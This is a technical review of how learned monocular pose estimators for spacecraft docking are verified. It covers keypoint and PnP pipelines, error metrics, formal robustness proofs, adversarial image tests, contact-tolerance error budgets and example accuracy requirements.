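# Assuring machine-learning perception for spacecraft rendezvous and docking: verification, simulated image datasets and the gap to flight

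## What a learned pose estimator does during a docking approach

In spacecraft rendezvous and docking, one spacecraft, the servicer, approaches another, the target, and attaches itself to it. Operators do this to refuel or repair satellites, prolong their lives and remove debris. Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles, for example, have taken over attitude and orbit control for commercial geostationary satellites (Cannon, 2025, *Beyond Earth*). To dock by itself, a servicer needs the target's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the servicer's camera, six numbers in all. Increasingly, a neural network estimates the pose from single camera images. Almost no labelled photographs from orbit exist, so developers train the network on synthetic images rendered from a 3D model of the target. They test it mostly on other synthetic images or on photographs of a mock-up in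 a laboratory.

### From far range to contact

The onboard software has three parts. Navigation estimates where the servicer is relative to the target, guidance plans a path within the safety limits, and control fires the thrusters to follow it. *Safe and Constrained Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (Petersen, Caverly and colleagues, 2023) describes these as a loop, with the camera feeding the navigation part. Because guidance and control act on the navigation estimate, an error in it changes how the spacecraft moves.

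Far from the target, the camera sees only a point of light, so it can measure the two angles that give the target's direction but not its orientation. Petersen and colleagues note that this works at ranges up to about 500 km but leaves the distance ambiguous, since relative orbits of different sizes can produce the same angles. Engineers resolve the ambiguity by using more realistic orbital dynamics in the navigation software, or by firing the thrusters at varied places along the orbit so that the candidate orbits can be told apart. Coarse information is enough for guidance at this stage. The controller in *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis of Model Predictive Control in Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2026), for example, recomputes its commands only every 120 seconds between 10 km and 300 m, and aims for a region with a tolerance of 50 m.

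The pose estimator is used once the target covers enough pixels for its shape to be visible. For example, if the target is 2 m across and the camera's focal length is 3,000 pixels, the target spans 6 pixels at 1 km, 60 at 100 m and 600 at 10 m. The servicer switches from angles-only navigation to pose estimation somewhere in that range. Park and D'Amico (2024) point out in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* that designers try to choose sensors whose working ranges overlap at this switch, but that the orbit and the size of the target do not always allow it.

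Missions draw the boundaries between stages differently, so saying that an estimator works during the final approach doesn't specify the distances it covers. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Elliptical-Orbit Rendezvous Under Mass Uncertainty* (2026) defines homing as 300 km to about 10 km, closing as about 10 km to 100 m, and the final approach as the last 100 m. In the design for OLEV, a servicer for geostationary satellites described in *An Image-Based Sensor System for Autonomous Rendez-Vous with Uncooperative Satellites* (2008), one set of cameras covered 2 km to 100 m and another covered 100 m to 5 m, after which a separate docking system took control.

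The safety zones are more uniform. Cannon reports the zones given by CONFERS, an industry body that publishes voluntary practices for satellite servicing, as spheres with radii of 10 km, 1 km and 200 m around the target. Inside the smallest sphere, the servicer must stay within a corridor of ±10° about the axis of the docking port. The servicer's operator makes a separate go/no-go decision before the far rendezvous, the close rendezvous and capture. After the last decision, the servicer passes what the European Space Agency (ESA) calls the point of no return.

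Orientation starts to matter because the corridor's axis follows the docking port. If the target tumbles, the corridor swings round with it, and the target's position alone is not enough to determine whether the servicer is inside. A common rule, given by Petersen and colleagues, caps the closing speed in proportion to the distance, so an estimator that overstates the distance by 10% permits a speed 10% too high. *Mission-Centric Requirements Analysis* also shortens the interval between updates to 10 seconds from 150 m inward, on the grounds that slower updates would let the servicer drift out of the corridor between commands. At contact, the sideways margin can shrink to about a centimetre.

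The light also changes along the way, partly because of the approach itself. When the servicer has the Sun behind it, it can cast a shadow on the target and hide the features the camera relies on. Petersen and colleagues treat this shadowing as a constraint on the path. The OLEV planners chose a trajectory on which the angle of the sunlight went from 9° at the start of the rendezvous to 65° at the handover to the docking system.

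### Cooperative and non-cooperative targets

The difficulty of the camera's task depends a good deal on the target. The task is easier with a cooperative target, which in Cannon's scheme sends telemetry, holds its attitude and does nothing to hinder capture. The target can also carry visual aids. *Guidance, Navigation and Control for Autonomous Rendezvous and Docking of Nano-Satellites* describes a CubeSat design in which a single filtered camera on the servicer detects arrays of light-emitting diodes on the target.

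A non-cooperative target provides none of these aids, but definitions of the term vary. Cannon calls a target uncooperative if it cannot report its status or control its attitude, and treats markers and capture fittings separately, as "preparedness". Under that definition, a dead satellite could be uncooperative and still carry markers. ESA is moving towards satellites with markers through *Design for Removal* (2025), which specifies how a three-dimensional marker must line up with the capture interface on future satellites. But in the literature on pose estimation, "non-cooperative" normally means that the target has neither a radio link nor markers, and the term has that meaning from here on.

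Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, state explicitly that their method assumes the target's geometry and the 3D positions of chosen points on it are known. Most of the methods below assume the same. A target that has lost a panel or had its insulation torn since launch would break this assumption, even if it were still classed as known.

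### Why a single camera

A lidar measures distance directly by timing reflected laser light, whereas distance has to be inferred from a single camera's images. But a lidar is heavy and uses a lot of power for a small satellite. Church and Nikolian quote a specification of 12.4 to 15.3 kg and about 71 W for the lidar used in the docking of MEV-1, the first Mission Extension Vehicle. Two cameras side by side can triangulate distance, but Park and D'Amico object that they need a wide separation beyond close proximity, as well as synchronised exposures and careful calibration. A single camera is light and cheap enough that a mission can carry a spare.

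A camera uses less power than lidar, but the saving is somewhat smaller than a comparison of the sensors alone suggests, because the network needs a computer. Church and Nikolian ran their largest network on a small commercial processor board and measured 32.0 W at 134 milliseconds per pass, or 10.8 W at 420 milliseconds. Smaller networks need less computation; Park and D'Amico report at most 40 milliseconds per image on a weaker board. A camera also depends on sunlight, and without an atmosphere to scatter it, shadows are black and metal surfaces glare.

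### The keypoint chain

Most current estimators use a network to predict where certain points on the target appear in the image, then calculate the pose from those points using geometry. Park and D'Amico trace this design to two teams that developed it independently for a 2019 competition run by Stanford University and ESA.

**Finding the target.** The software first draws a box around the target and crops the image to it. The images in that competition measured 1920 × 1200 pixels, but many networks accept only 224 × 224. Shrinking the whole image to fit would reduce a target 60 pixels wide to about 7 pixels, so cropping first preserves detail. The box can come from a separate detection network or, once tracking is under way, from the navigation software's own prediction. Park and D'Amico make the box square to avoid distorting the target, and enlarge it by 20% to avoid cutting any of the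 target off.

The box also gives a first guess at distance. Sharma and D'Amico (2019), in *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks*, use

$$d \approx \frac{f L}{\ell},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $L$ the diagonal size of the target and $\ell$ the diagonal of the box in pixels. With the camera and target of the earlier illustration, an error of one pixel in $\ell$ shifts the distance by about 1.7 m at 100 m, but by only 1.7 cm at 10 m. Distance is the weak side of a single camera, and it improves quickly as the servicer closes in.

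Published accuracy figures often leave out the detection step. Park and D'Amico crop their test images with the correct box, taken from the ground truth (the reference pose attached to each image), and so do Church and Nikolian. Their results therefore measure the later steps given a good crop, and exclude failures such as the detector locking onto the Earth's limb instead of the target.

Before training, the developers choose a set of keypoints, typically corners and antenna tips, whose 3D coordinates they know from a design model. If no such model exists, they can reconstruct one from several views. Most published tests use Tango, a small satellite with 11 keypoints. For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap, a coarse grid whose values peak where the network places the point. The training target is a heatmap with a small Gaussian blob centred on the true location, and training reduces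 the squared difference between this target and the network's output. In Park and D'Amico's design, the heatmap has a quarter of the crop's resolution, 56 × 56 cells for a crop of 224 × 224, so the software has to refine the peak's position to a fraction of a cell. The spread of the peak gives a rough measure of uncertainty, but testing has to establish whether it reflects the actual error.

**Solving for the pose.** The third step, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), contains no learning in its usual form. A keypoint with coordinates $X_i$ on the target lands in the image at $(u_i, v_i)$ according to

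$$w_i \begin{bmatrix} u_i \\ v_i \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = K \left( R X_i + t \right),$$

where $R$ is the target's rotation, $t$ its position in front of the camera, $K$ a matrix holding the focal lengths and image centre, and $w_i$ the depth of the point. PnP runs this backwards and looks for the $R$ and $t$ that best place all the keypoints where the network found them. Each keypoint supplies two equations for six unknowns, so 11 of them leave plenty to spare.

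The spare equations are useful because PnP is sensitive to large keypoint errors. Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, describe the usual defence, RANSAC, which solves for the pose from small random subsets of keypoints, keeps the solution that fits the most keypoints, and discards the keypoints that don't fit it. Even a good network can produce keypoints too inaccurate for PnP to recover a usable pose. In some of Church and Nikolian's configurations, a single image produced a position error of 500 m or more, enough to dominate the average over several thousand images.

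The pose, or in some designs the keypoint locations with their uncertainties, then goes to a navigation filter. The filter predicts how the target should have moved since the last image and blends the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller stated uncertainty. An occasional bad estimate can therefore do little harm, provided its stated uncertainty is large. Park and D'Amico take as their reference CPOD, a CubeSat mission launched in 2022. Its rendezvous software updated only every two seconds, and its image processing still often overran that cycle.

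The filter may also supply the next crop, so an error in its state estimate can affect later estimates. If the state drifts far enough, the crop misses part of the target, the keypoints become less accurate, and the drift gets worse. Tests that treat each image separately do not reveal this feedback.

### Networks that output the pose directly

The alternative is a single network that takes the image and returns seven numbers, three for position and four for orientation. Pauly and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a network needs no 3D model of the target or camera parameters, only images labelled with poses. But because the network learns the camera's properties during training, a change of lens or focus calls for new training data, which is a drawback for anyone who has to vouch for the system. In the keypoint chain, the same change alters a few entries in $K$.

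Keypoint methods have also generally been more accurate. Sharma and D'Amico objected early on that direct regression needs delicate tuning to behave predictably, and that sorting images into a fixed list of orientations needs a very long list to be precise. Their own network combined the two, first picking the nearest orientations from a list and then computing weights to interpolate between them. Heatmap methods later won the competitions of 2019 and 2021. Church and Nikolian report that recent direct networks trained on synthetic images still average rotation errors above 11° on laboratory images, compared with a few degrees or less for the better keypoint methods. These figures come from different teams with different training recipes, so they do not prove that direct regression is inherently less accurate.

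Keypoints also make a pose estimate easier to review, because an engineer can draw the predicted points over the image and see which one is wrong. A network that predicts the pose directly outputs only seven numbers, with no intermediate result to check in this way.

### Measuring the error

Nearly all published tests use the same measures, which Park and D'Amico set out as follows. Write $t$ for the true position and $\tilde{t}$ for the estimate, and $q$ and $\tilde{q}$ for the true and estimated orientation as unit quaternions, a way of encoding a rotation in four numbers. Then

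$$e_t = \lVert \tilde{t} - t \rVert, \qquad \bar{e}_t = \frac{e_t}{\lVert t \rVert},$$

$$e_q = 2 \arccos \left| \langle \tilde{q}, q \rangle \right|, \qquad e_{\text{pose}} = e_q + \bar{e}_t.$$

The first is the translation error in metres, and the second is that error divided by the distance. The third is the angle of the single rotation that aligns the estimated orientation with the true one. It uses an absolute value because $q$ and $-q$ represent the same rotation. The pose score is the sum of the second and third, with the angle in radians.

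Suppose the target is 10 m straight ahead, at $t = (0, 0, 10)$, and the estimate is $(0.03, 0.04, 10.12)$. The translation error is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144} = 0.13$ m, or 0.013 of the distance. If the estimated orientation is off by 3°, the inner product of the true and estimated quaternions is $\cos 1.5° \approx 0.99966$, which gives $e_q = 3°$, or 0.052 radians. The pose score is about $0.013 + 0.052 = 0.065$.

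Most of that score comes from rotation error, although a docking engineer might worry more about the position error, since 12 of its 13 centimetres lie along the line of sight. An error of 1% in distance adds as much to the score as 0.57° of rotation, a convention that isn't based on the requirements of any docking mechanism. Dividing by distance also hides the absolute size of the position error, since 0.013 means 1.3 m at 100 m and 1.3 cm at 1 m. Rotation error can itself cause position error at the docking port. If the port lies 1 m from the origin of the target's coordinates, a 3° rotation error alone can displace its estimated position by 5 cm.

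The reference poses for laboratory images contain errors, so Park and D'Amico count a rotation error below 0.169° as zero, and do the same for a translation error below 0.00217 of the distance, about 2 cm at 10 m. Church and Nikolian do not apply this threshold to their rotation figures, so close comparisons between the two sets are slightly unfair to their later work.

Measures like these are used for verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, such as a limit on rotation error under stated lighting. Validation checks that the system does its intended job in the conditions it will actually meet. A system can satisfy every written requirement and still fail validation. Assurance is the broader work of building justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it draws on both verification and validation.

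## Why a learned pose estimator is hard to verify

Engineers normally verify flight software by checking it piece by piece against written requirements. For example, a servicer may be required to retreat if it is closer than 10 m and closing faster than 5 cm per second. The team traces this requirement to the function that implements it, and a second engineer reads the function to check the comparison and the units. Testers then feed in values on both sides of each limit, such as 9.9 m and 6 cm per second, and check that the output matches the requirement. A tool records which statements and branches the tests execute. This measure, called structural coverage, exposes code that no test has exercised.

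Much of a keypoint estimator can go through the same process, including the PnP solver, the navigation filter and the code that runs the network, but the trained weights cannot. Suppose a requirement limits the rotation error to 3° under stated lighting. Engineers can trace it as far as the file of weights, but no particular weight implements the limit, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading the weights. Code coverage is also uninformative, because most networks perform the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single all-black image would execute nearly every line. Testers could count each neuron's on and off states as two branches, but 1,000 neurons allow up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$.

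ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, accepts in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) that its software-quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and not learning systems. It also considers complete verification of a complex model's behaviour typically infeasible. ECSS still advises projects to apply the ordinary standards as far as they can, but it excludes the highest criticality category from the handbook.

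### Where testing falls short

Code review and coverage are of little use for the weights, so verification relies mostly on tests. But nobody can write down the correct output for every pattern of pixels. A renderer supplies the true pose for each image it makes, so a tester can check those images, but a full specification would also have to cover images that nobody has rendered. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced this problem with an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, because stating which images the network must handle would have meant defining every image that looks like a runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe the same obstacle in automatic landing as the lack of a mathematical model relating the aircraft's position to the camera image. In docking, the projection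 equation behind PnP supplies part of such a model. It gives the position of each keypoint in the image, but not the brightness of the pixels there. Some images also have no single correct answer. If sunlight reaches only one plain panel of the target, several poses may fit the image equally well.

There are also far too many possible inputs to enumerate. The runway images measured only 8 × 16 pixels, yet 128 pixels with 256 grey levels each allow about $10^{308}$ different images. For a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, the count has more than 120,000 digits. These counts overstate the problem, because nearly all of the images are noise that no camera would record. But a grid of physical conditions, with ten values for each of the six pose numbers and for two angles of sunlight, still requires 100 million images. That grid is coarse, with up to 36° between neighbouring orientations, and it ignores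 exposure, background and reflections.

Labelled images from orbit are also scarce. Software that takes a distance as input can be tested with the exact number it would receive in flight, such as 9.9 m, but a rendered image differs from the one the camera would take. Sharma and D'Amico's SPEED dataset combines photographs of a mock-up with renderings, some of which are laid over weather-satellite photographs of the Earth. A network that passes a test on such images has met its requirement only for that renderer and that laboratory. Whether it would also pass in orbit depends on how closely the images resemble flight images, which the test can't establish.

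Average errors can hide the failures that matter most. A network that is 1° off on 999 images and 180° off on one has an average error of only 1.18°. Such failures also tend to come in runs, because they depend on the view or the light. During a slow approach, the servicer's camera may capture the same confusing view in many successive images, and the filter cannot average out an error that keeps repeating. This complicates the usual safety calculation. ECSS gives the example of an aviation requirement that a catastrophic event have a probability below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Converting a test-set error rate, which is a share of images, into a probability per approach requires knowing how often each condition will occur and how long it will last. Redundancy may also help less than usual, since a second network trained on the same images could fail on the same view.

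The network can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate, which makes the error more dangerous. Training only rewards heatmaps that match the target blobs on the training images, and nothing in that objective makes the peak spread out when an image is unfamiliar. On a nearly symmetric target, the network can place a sharp peak on the wrong corner, and the filter will then give the bad measurement a large weight. Developers can calibrate these confidence values against measured errors, but only for conditions in which they have labelled images.

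Finally, test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. When engineers patch ordinary code, they can see which lines changed and work out which tests to repeat, but retraining can change every weight. Because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, two runs on the same data can produce networks that have the same average error but fail on different images. Compression has a similar but smaller effect. Storing a weight in 8 bits instead of 32 rounds it to one of 256 levels, and the rounding errors can accumulate through the layers. A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image on the same hardware, so tests are repeatable. But the team has to test the compressed version that will fly, and repeat the tests after any retraining.

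### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces a finite set of test images with a proof about a whole range of them. For an image $x$ and a network $f$, the standard property is

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

In words, if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no output changes by more than $\delta$.

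A common way to prove this is to calculate a range that contains every possible output of each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and that range becomes an input to the next layer. The ranges soon become wider than necessary because they don't record how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons both output $a$, their difference is always zero, but the ranges alone only show that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false property, but it can fail to certify a true one. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces gives tighter ranges but requires more computation.

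A small pixel bound describes sensor noise reasonably well, but not glare or shadow. A bound of 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two grey levels, whereas a shadow falling across a panel might take thousands of neighbouring pixels from 200 down to 5. Raising the bound to 195 levels would include the shadow, but it would also include images in which the target has nearly disappeared, and no estimator could keep its pose error small on all of them. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* that a pixel bound treats every pixel as independent, while changes in light, weather or motion blur affect many pixels together.

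Their alternative lets the user choose an original image and several altered versions, and proves the property for every blend of them. Two altered images, one brighter and one darker, cover all the brightness levels in between. This works less well for a moving shadow, because blending two images with the shadow's edge in different places produces two faint edges rather than one edge halfway between them.

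Luo and colleagues tested the method on parked airliners, using 23 keypoints and PnP, a problem closely related to docking. Their smaller network had about 657,000 trainable parameters and took images of 64 × 64 pixels. They allowed 10° of rotation error about each axis, and position errors of 4 m along two axes and 20 m along the third. For brightness shifts of up to two grey levels, they verified 56% of the images on which the unaltered estimate was acceptable. Widening every tolerance by half raised this to 88.5%. The method also worked on a network with about 12 million parameters, tested at the wider tolerances with 3 × 3 pixel squares as the disturbance. When the squares were placed over keypoints, they verified 94% of images, taking an average of 26 minutes per image.

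These proofs are strict only for the keypoints. Luo and colleagues converted the pose tolerance into a tolerance for each keypoint using a linear approximation of PnP, which they checked by sampling. At the wider tolerance, about 0.3% of the sampled keypoint errors that were within tolerance still moved the pose outside its tolerance.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, returned to the smaller network and bounded the keypoint errors jointly instead of one at a time, which accepts more combinations of harmless errors. The proportion verified at 10° rose to 99%. Their results for brightness shifts of up to two grey levels, starting from 200 images, cover progressively smaller rotation tolerances, with the position tolerances reduced in proportion.

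| Rotation tolerance | Unaltered images within tolerance | Of these, passed 100 random tests | Of these, formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 200 | 200 | 198 |
| 5° | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 2° | 190 | 190 | 121 |
| 1° | 97 | 86 | 7 |

At 1°, sampling found a failure for 11 of the 97 images and the proof succeeded for 7. The remaining 79 are undecided because they passed every random test but the ranges were too wide for a proof. These results are for a change of only two grey levels, which is a very slight change of light. Docking will probably need tolerances near the bottom of this table, since rotation error also shifts the estimated position of the docking port.

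### From one image to a whole approach

Each estimate affects where the servicer takes its next image, so a bound on one estimate does not prove that the servicer stays in its corridor. To prove a property of the whole approach, a verifier needs a model that gives the possible images at every position.

To verify a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate its 8 × 16 input images. The generator took the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represented other variation, such as the visibility of the centreline. Joining the two networks produced a single network with only four inputs. The verifier divided the possible positions and headings into cells, bounded the steering command in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close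 to its centre, for every image the generator can produce. But the generator had learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the proof does not cover real images that the generator cannot reproduce.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of images a system may meet. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, still call the verification of vision-based systems largely open. On an emergency-braking benchmark with generated images, their procedure resolved every starting state, meaning that it either proved the region containing that state safe or found a failure there. The best earlier verifier had left 38% unresolved. On the colour version of the benchmark, their procedure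 resolved over 80%, a figure that counts both outcomes.

Akinwande and colleagues also tied the variation in their image model to physical quantities such as lighting. This is useful for docking because an engineer could state the range of conditions that a proof covers. But these quantities rescale whole channels of the image, and a shadow edge moving across the target would probably need a richer model.

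Existing proofs about spacecraft docking cover networks that receive the relative position and velocity as numbers, and no comparable proof appears to exist for docking by camera. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports a proof for a network that controls docking in two dimensions. It shows that from anywhere in a bounded region, the spacecraft eventually docks and never does so above a safe speed. The programme's team regards this as the state of the art, and also as evidence that current methods are limited to small inputs and simple dynamics. Even in this simple setting, large networks did not stay reliably safe in the 4,000 simulated trials per network design in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), although small ones could learn to dock reliably. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis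 of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) bounds the effect of thrust disturbances on a 12 kg spacecraft whose network adds a correction to a conventional controller.

### Tests with deliberately altered images

Testers can also look for failures directly by altering images and measuring the effect on the pose estimate. In Luo and Liu's random tests, pasting one vehicle or person into the image caused no failures at a 10° tolerance, wherever the object was placed. At a 1° tolerance, 89% of images passed when the object was clear of the aircraft and 76% when it overlapped the aircraft. How robust an estimator appears can therefore depend on the tolerance used in the test.

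A more severe test chooses the alteration that harms the network most. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, did this for a network that outputs the pose directly, trained on rendered approaches to the Jason-1 satellite from 60 m to 10 m. They computed how the network's error $L$ responds to each pixel, then moved every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it:

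$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each pixel changes by about 13 of 255 grey levels. Wang and colleagues then trained a second network to recognise altered images from how each part of the image influenced the pose estimate. It classified 99.21% of simulated cases and 96.29% of laboratory cases correctly, with about one error in every 27 laboratory cases. An operator would also want to know when an unaltered image produces a bad pose, which this network was not trained to detect.

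An attacker would need to know the network's weights, or imitate them well, and be able to change the image before the network receives it. These tests use disturbances chosen to cause errors, unlike the effects of sunlight, so they give little indication of how often an estimator will fail in orbit. They do show that testers cannot assume a good result on one image carries over to others that look almost the same. The effects can also build up in closed loop. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of small disturbances that could steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

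### Would a classical algorithm be easier to verify?

Classical vision also fails where glare saturates the sensor. A classical algorithm uses hand-written rules to find edges or corners, then matches them to a 3D model. In a saturated area every pixel has the maximum value, so neither a classical algorithm nor a network can recover an edge there. Wang and colleagues expect networks to perform better than classical methods under changing light and against cluttered backgrounds. They describe an early network that outperformed a classical design, although it gave only a coarse pose. Returning to classical vision could therefore reduce accuracy without solving the glare problem.

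*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) distinguishes between problems caused by the task and problems caused by the technique. In docking, the missing specification, the huge range of inputs, the near-symmetric views and the lack of flight images for testing come from the task, and would be problems for a classical algorithm too. Problems with confidence values come partly from the task and partly from the technique. A classical matcher can also report a good fit to the wrong pose, but an engineer knows how it calculated the fit.

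Unreadable weights, the unpredictable effects of retraining and dependence on training images are specific to learned estimators. The dependence on training images makes the shortage of flight images more serious, because if developers train and test on the same kind of unrealistic image, the flaw harms the estimator and the test fails to reveal it. When glare makes a classical algorithm fail, an engineer can often find the threshold that let a false edge through, change it and work out which other images the change affects. The usual repair for a network is to add images and retrain it, after which the earlier test results no longer apply.

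## Stating the required accuracy and the operating conditions

Because engineers verify the trained weights mainly by testing, they need requirements that a test can check. For a pose estimator, these requirements must state the largest error the mission can tolerate and the conditions in which the estimator must stay within that limit. ESA lists a lack of technical requirements and verification methods among the difficulties of close-proximity operations, so each project still has to derive many of these requirements itself.

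### From hazards to requirements

The derivation starts with the hazards. For uncrewed servicing, *Safety in GNC systems design for In-Orbit Servicing during close proximity operations* (Comellini, Casu and colleagues, 2023) equates safety mainly with not creating debris. The hazards it lists include a collision between servicer and target, damage to a working target, and failed servicing that strands one or both spacecraft. Exhaust from the servicer's thrusters, called the plume, can also push or contaminate the target, though contamination is not a concern if the target is already debris.

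Engineers then work out how a wrong pose estimate could lead to each hazard. A collision can happen if the target is closer than estimated, or if the servicer has left its corridor undetected. Comellini and colleagues define two corridors near the target, each with limits on position, closing speed, relative orientation and rotation rate. Leaving the approach corridor cancels the approach at a minimum, and leaving the abort corridor triggers an abort. The software checks estimated values against these limits, so the gap between the two corridors has to be wider than the estimator's error.

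Capture fails if the docking ring arrives too far off centre, too tilted or too fast. Unnecessary thruster firings near the target can also damage it if the exhaust plume hits it. For example, if the estimated position jumps by half a metre between two images, the controller may fire the thrusters to correct a movement that never happened.

The requirements on the estimator must therefore specify the permitted error at each distance, the maximum rate of gross errors, how long a run of bad estimates may last, and the maximum delay. They must also require the estimator to flag estimates that the servicer shouldn't use. AMLAS, a process for building safety arguments about machine learning, likewise derives the requirements on a learned component from the hazards of the whole system.

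### Contact tolerances and the error budget

NASA's *International Docking System Standard (IDSS) Interface Definition Document (IDD)* (2022) gives figures for the capture hazard. It defines a common docking port for vehicles of about 5 tonnes and above, and recommends that the mechanism still capture when the rings first touch up to 0.10 m off centre, with up to 4° of tilt and 4° of roll. The closing speed should be between 0.05 and 0.10 m/s, the sideways speed at most 0.04 m/s, and the rotation rates at most 0.20° per second. Designers have to assume that all these errors can reach their limits at the same time. A satellite without this port has its own limits, which can be much tighter.

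An orientation error uses up part of the sideways allowance, because the servicer lines up with an axis that extends outwards from the port. If the estimated orientation is wrong by an angle $\theta$, the estimated axis at range $r$ lies a distance

$$s = r \tan\theta$$

from the true one. An error of 1° therefore displaces the axis by about 0.175 m at 10 m and 0.017 m at 1 m. The displacement at 10 m is tolerable because a corridor of ±10° extends 1.76 m to each side of the axis there. But it is already more than the mechanism can accept at contact, so the error in metres has to shrink as the servicer closes in.

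Rondao, He and Aouf (2024), in *AI-based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space refuelling*, cite a rule of thumb for the final approach of 1% of range for position and 1° for orientation. They relaxed these to 5% and 5° for their own project, in which a robotic arm brought the two parts together. The budget below applies both versions at a range of 1 m, for a project that requires the servicer to be within 0.10 m of the docking axis by that point. It assumes the worst case, in which the whole position error is sideways. The calibration, filter and control figures are illustrative. The filter figure corresponds to an uncorrected delay of 0.5 seconds at the maximum sideways speed.

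| Source of sideways error at 1 m | With 1% and 1° | With 5% and 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated position | 0.010 m | 0.050 m |
| Estimated orientation | 0.017 m | 0.087 m |
| Camera calibration and mounting | 0.015 m | 0.015 m |
| Filter delay | 0.020 m | 0.020 m |
| Control error | 0.030 m | 0.030 m |
| Sum | 0.092 m | 0.202 m |

Under the stricter rule, the estimator uses 2.7 cm of the 10 cm limit and the other sources use 6.5 cm, which leaves less than 1 cm. Under the relaxed rule, the estimator alone exceeds the limit.

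Simple addition is pessimistic, since the errors are unlikely to peak together in the same direction. If they were independent, engineers could take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 4.4 cm for the stricter rule. But if the camera sits 1.5 cm from where the software assumes, that error lasts for the whole approach, and a network can repeat the same mistake over many similar views, so I would not trust a budget that fits only when every error is independent. Adding the estimator and calibration errors directly, and using the root of the sum of squares only for the filter and control errors, gives about 7.9 cm.

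The 4° limit on tilt needs its own error budget. An estimator with a 1° error leaves 3° for camera mounting and attitude control, whereas a 5° error alone exceeds the limit. The rate limits are also demanding, because two estimates taken one second apart, each 1° wrong in opposite directions, imply a false rotation of 2° per second, ten times the limit at contact. The filter therefore has to average over many images to measure the rate, but more averaging makes it slower to respond to real movement.

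### Why a mean error is not enough

Rondao and colleagues trained a network on ten rendered dockings with the International Space Station and tested it on two more, at 10 images per second. In one test run the mean position error was 1.81% of range, well below their 5% limit. But the error exceeded 5% for a stretch of roughly 12 seconds, about 3.7% of the 332-second run. The servicer was moving sideways at 0.09 to 0.12 m/s then, so it would have travelled more than 1 m while its position estimates were out of tolerance. In the other run the error exceeded the limit only in a single spike lasting about three images.

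A limit on the share of bad images isn't enough either, because a filter cannot average out many similar errors in a row. The same 3.7% would be far less dangerous if the bad images were scattered singly through the run.

Gallet, Marabotto and Chambon, in *Exploring AI-Based Satellite Pose Estimation*, argue that closed-loop use calls for a commitment to error quantiles, such as the error that 90% of estimates stay below. They model the spread of errors as a function of distance $z$,

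$$\sigma(z) = a + bz + cz^2,$$

and count outliers separately. Their network produced poses both through keypoints and PnP and by direct regression. On nominal images, the keypoint poses had 90% error measures of 7° and 1.2 m, against 14° and 2.2 m for the direct ones. But 30% of the keypoint results were outliers, against 15% of the direct results. An outlier here is an error beyond the range that would hold 99% of a fitted Gaussian distribution, so not every outlier is a gross error. Even so, the better choice depends on whether the mission is more sensitive to typical errors or to rare large ones. Errors along the line of sight were also much larger than errors across it, which is a reason to set separate limits for each direction.

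The longest tolerable run of bad estimates depends on how quickly the servicer could leave its corridor. Starting on the axis and drifting sideways at 0.04 m/s, it would leave a ±10° corridor after 44 seconds at a range of 10 m, but after 4.4 seconds at 1 m. If detection and braking take 2 seconds, the longest tolerable run at 1 m is 2.4 seconds. The limit should be stated in seconds rather than in images, because 2.4 seconds covers 24 images at 10 per second but only one at the CPOD mission's two-second interval.

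Delay matters more when the target spins. At 2° per second, a perfect estimate is off by 1° after half a second. The filter can correct for a known delay by predicting forward, so the requirement should also cover the accuracy of each image's time stamp.

The requirement to flag unreliable estimates needs two limits, one on how many wrong estimates the software accepts as valid and one on how many good estimates it rejects. Without the second limit, software that rejected every estimate would meet the requirement. The rules for aborting in response to these flags are a separate design task.

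For the approach in the budget, a requirement might then read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

- From 10 m to 1 m, in the listed operating conditions, at least 99% of estimates marked valid shall be within 1% of range and 1° of the true pose.
- No run of estimates marked valid with errors above 5% of range or 5° shall last longer than 2 seconds, and orientation flips marked valid shall occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 images.
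- Each estimate shall reach the filter within 0.5 seconds of the exposure, with a time stamp accurate to 10 milliseconds.
- The software shall reject no more than 5% of estimates that meet the accuracy limits.

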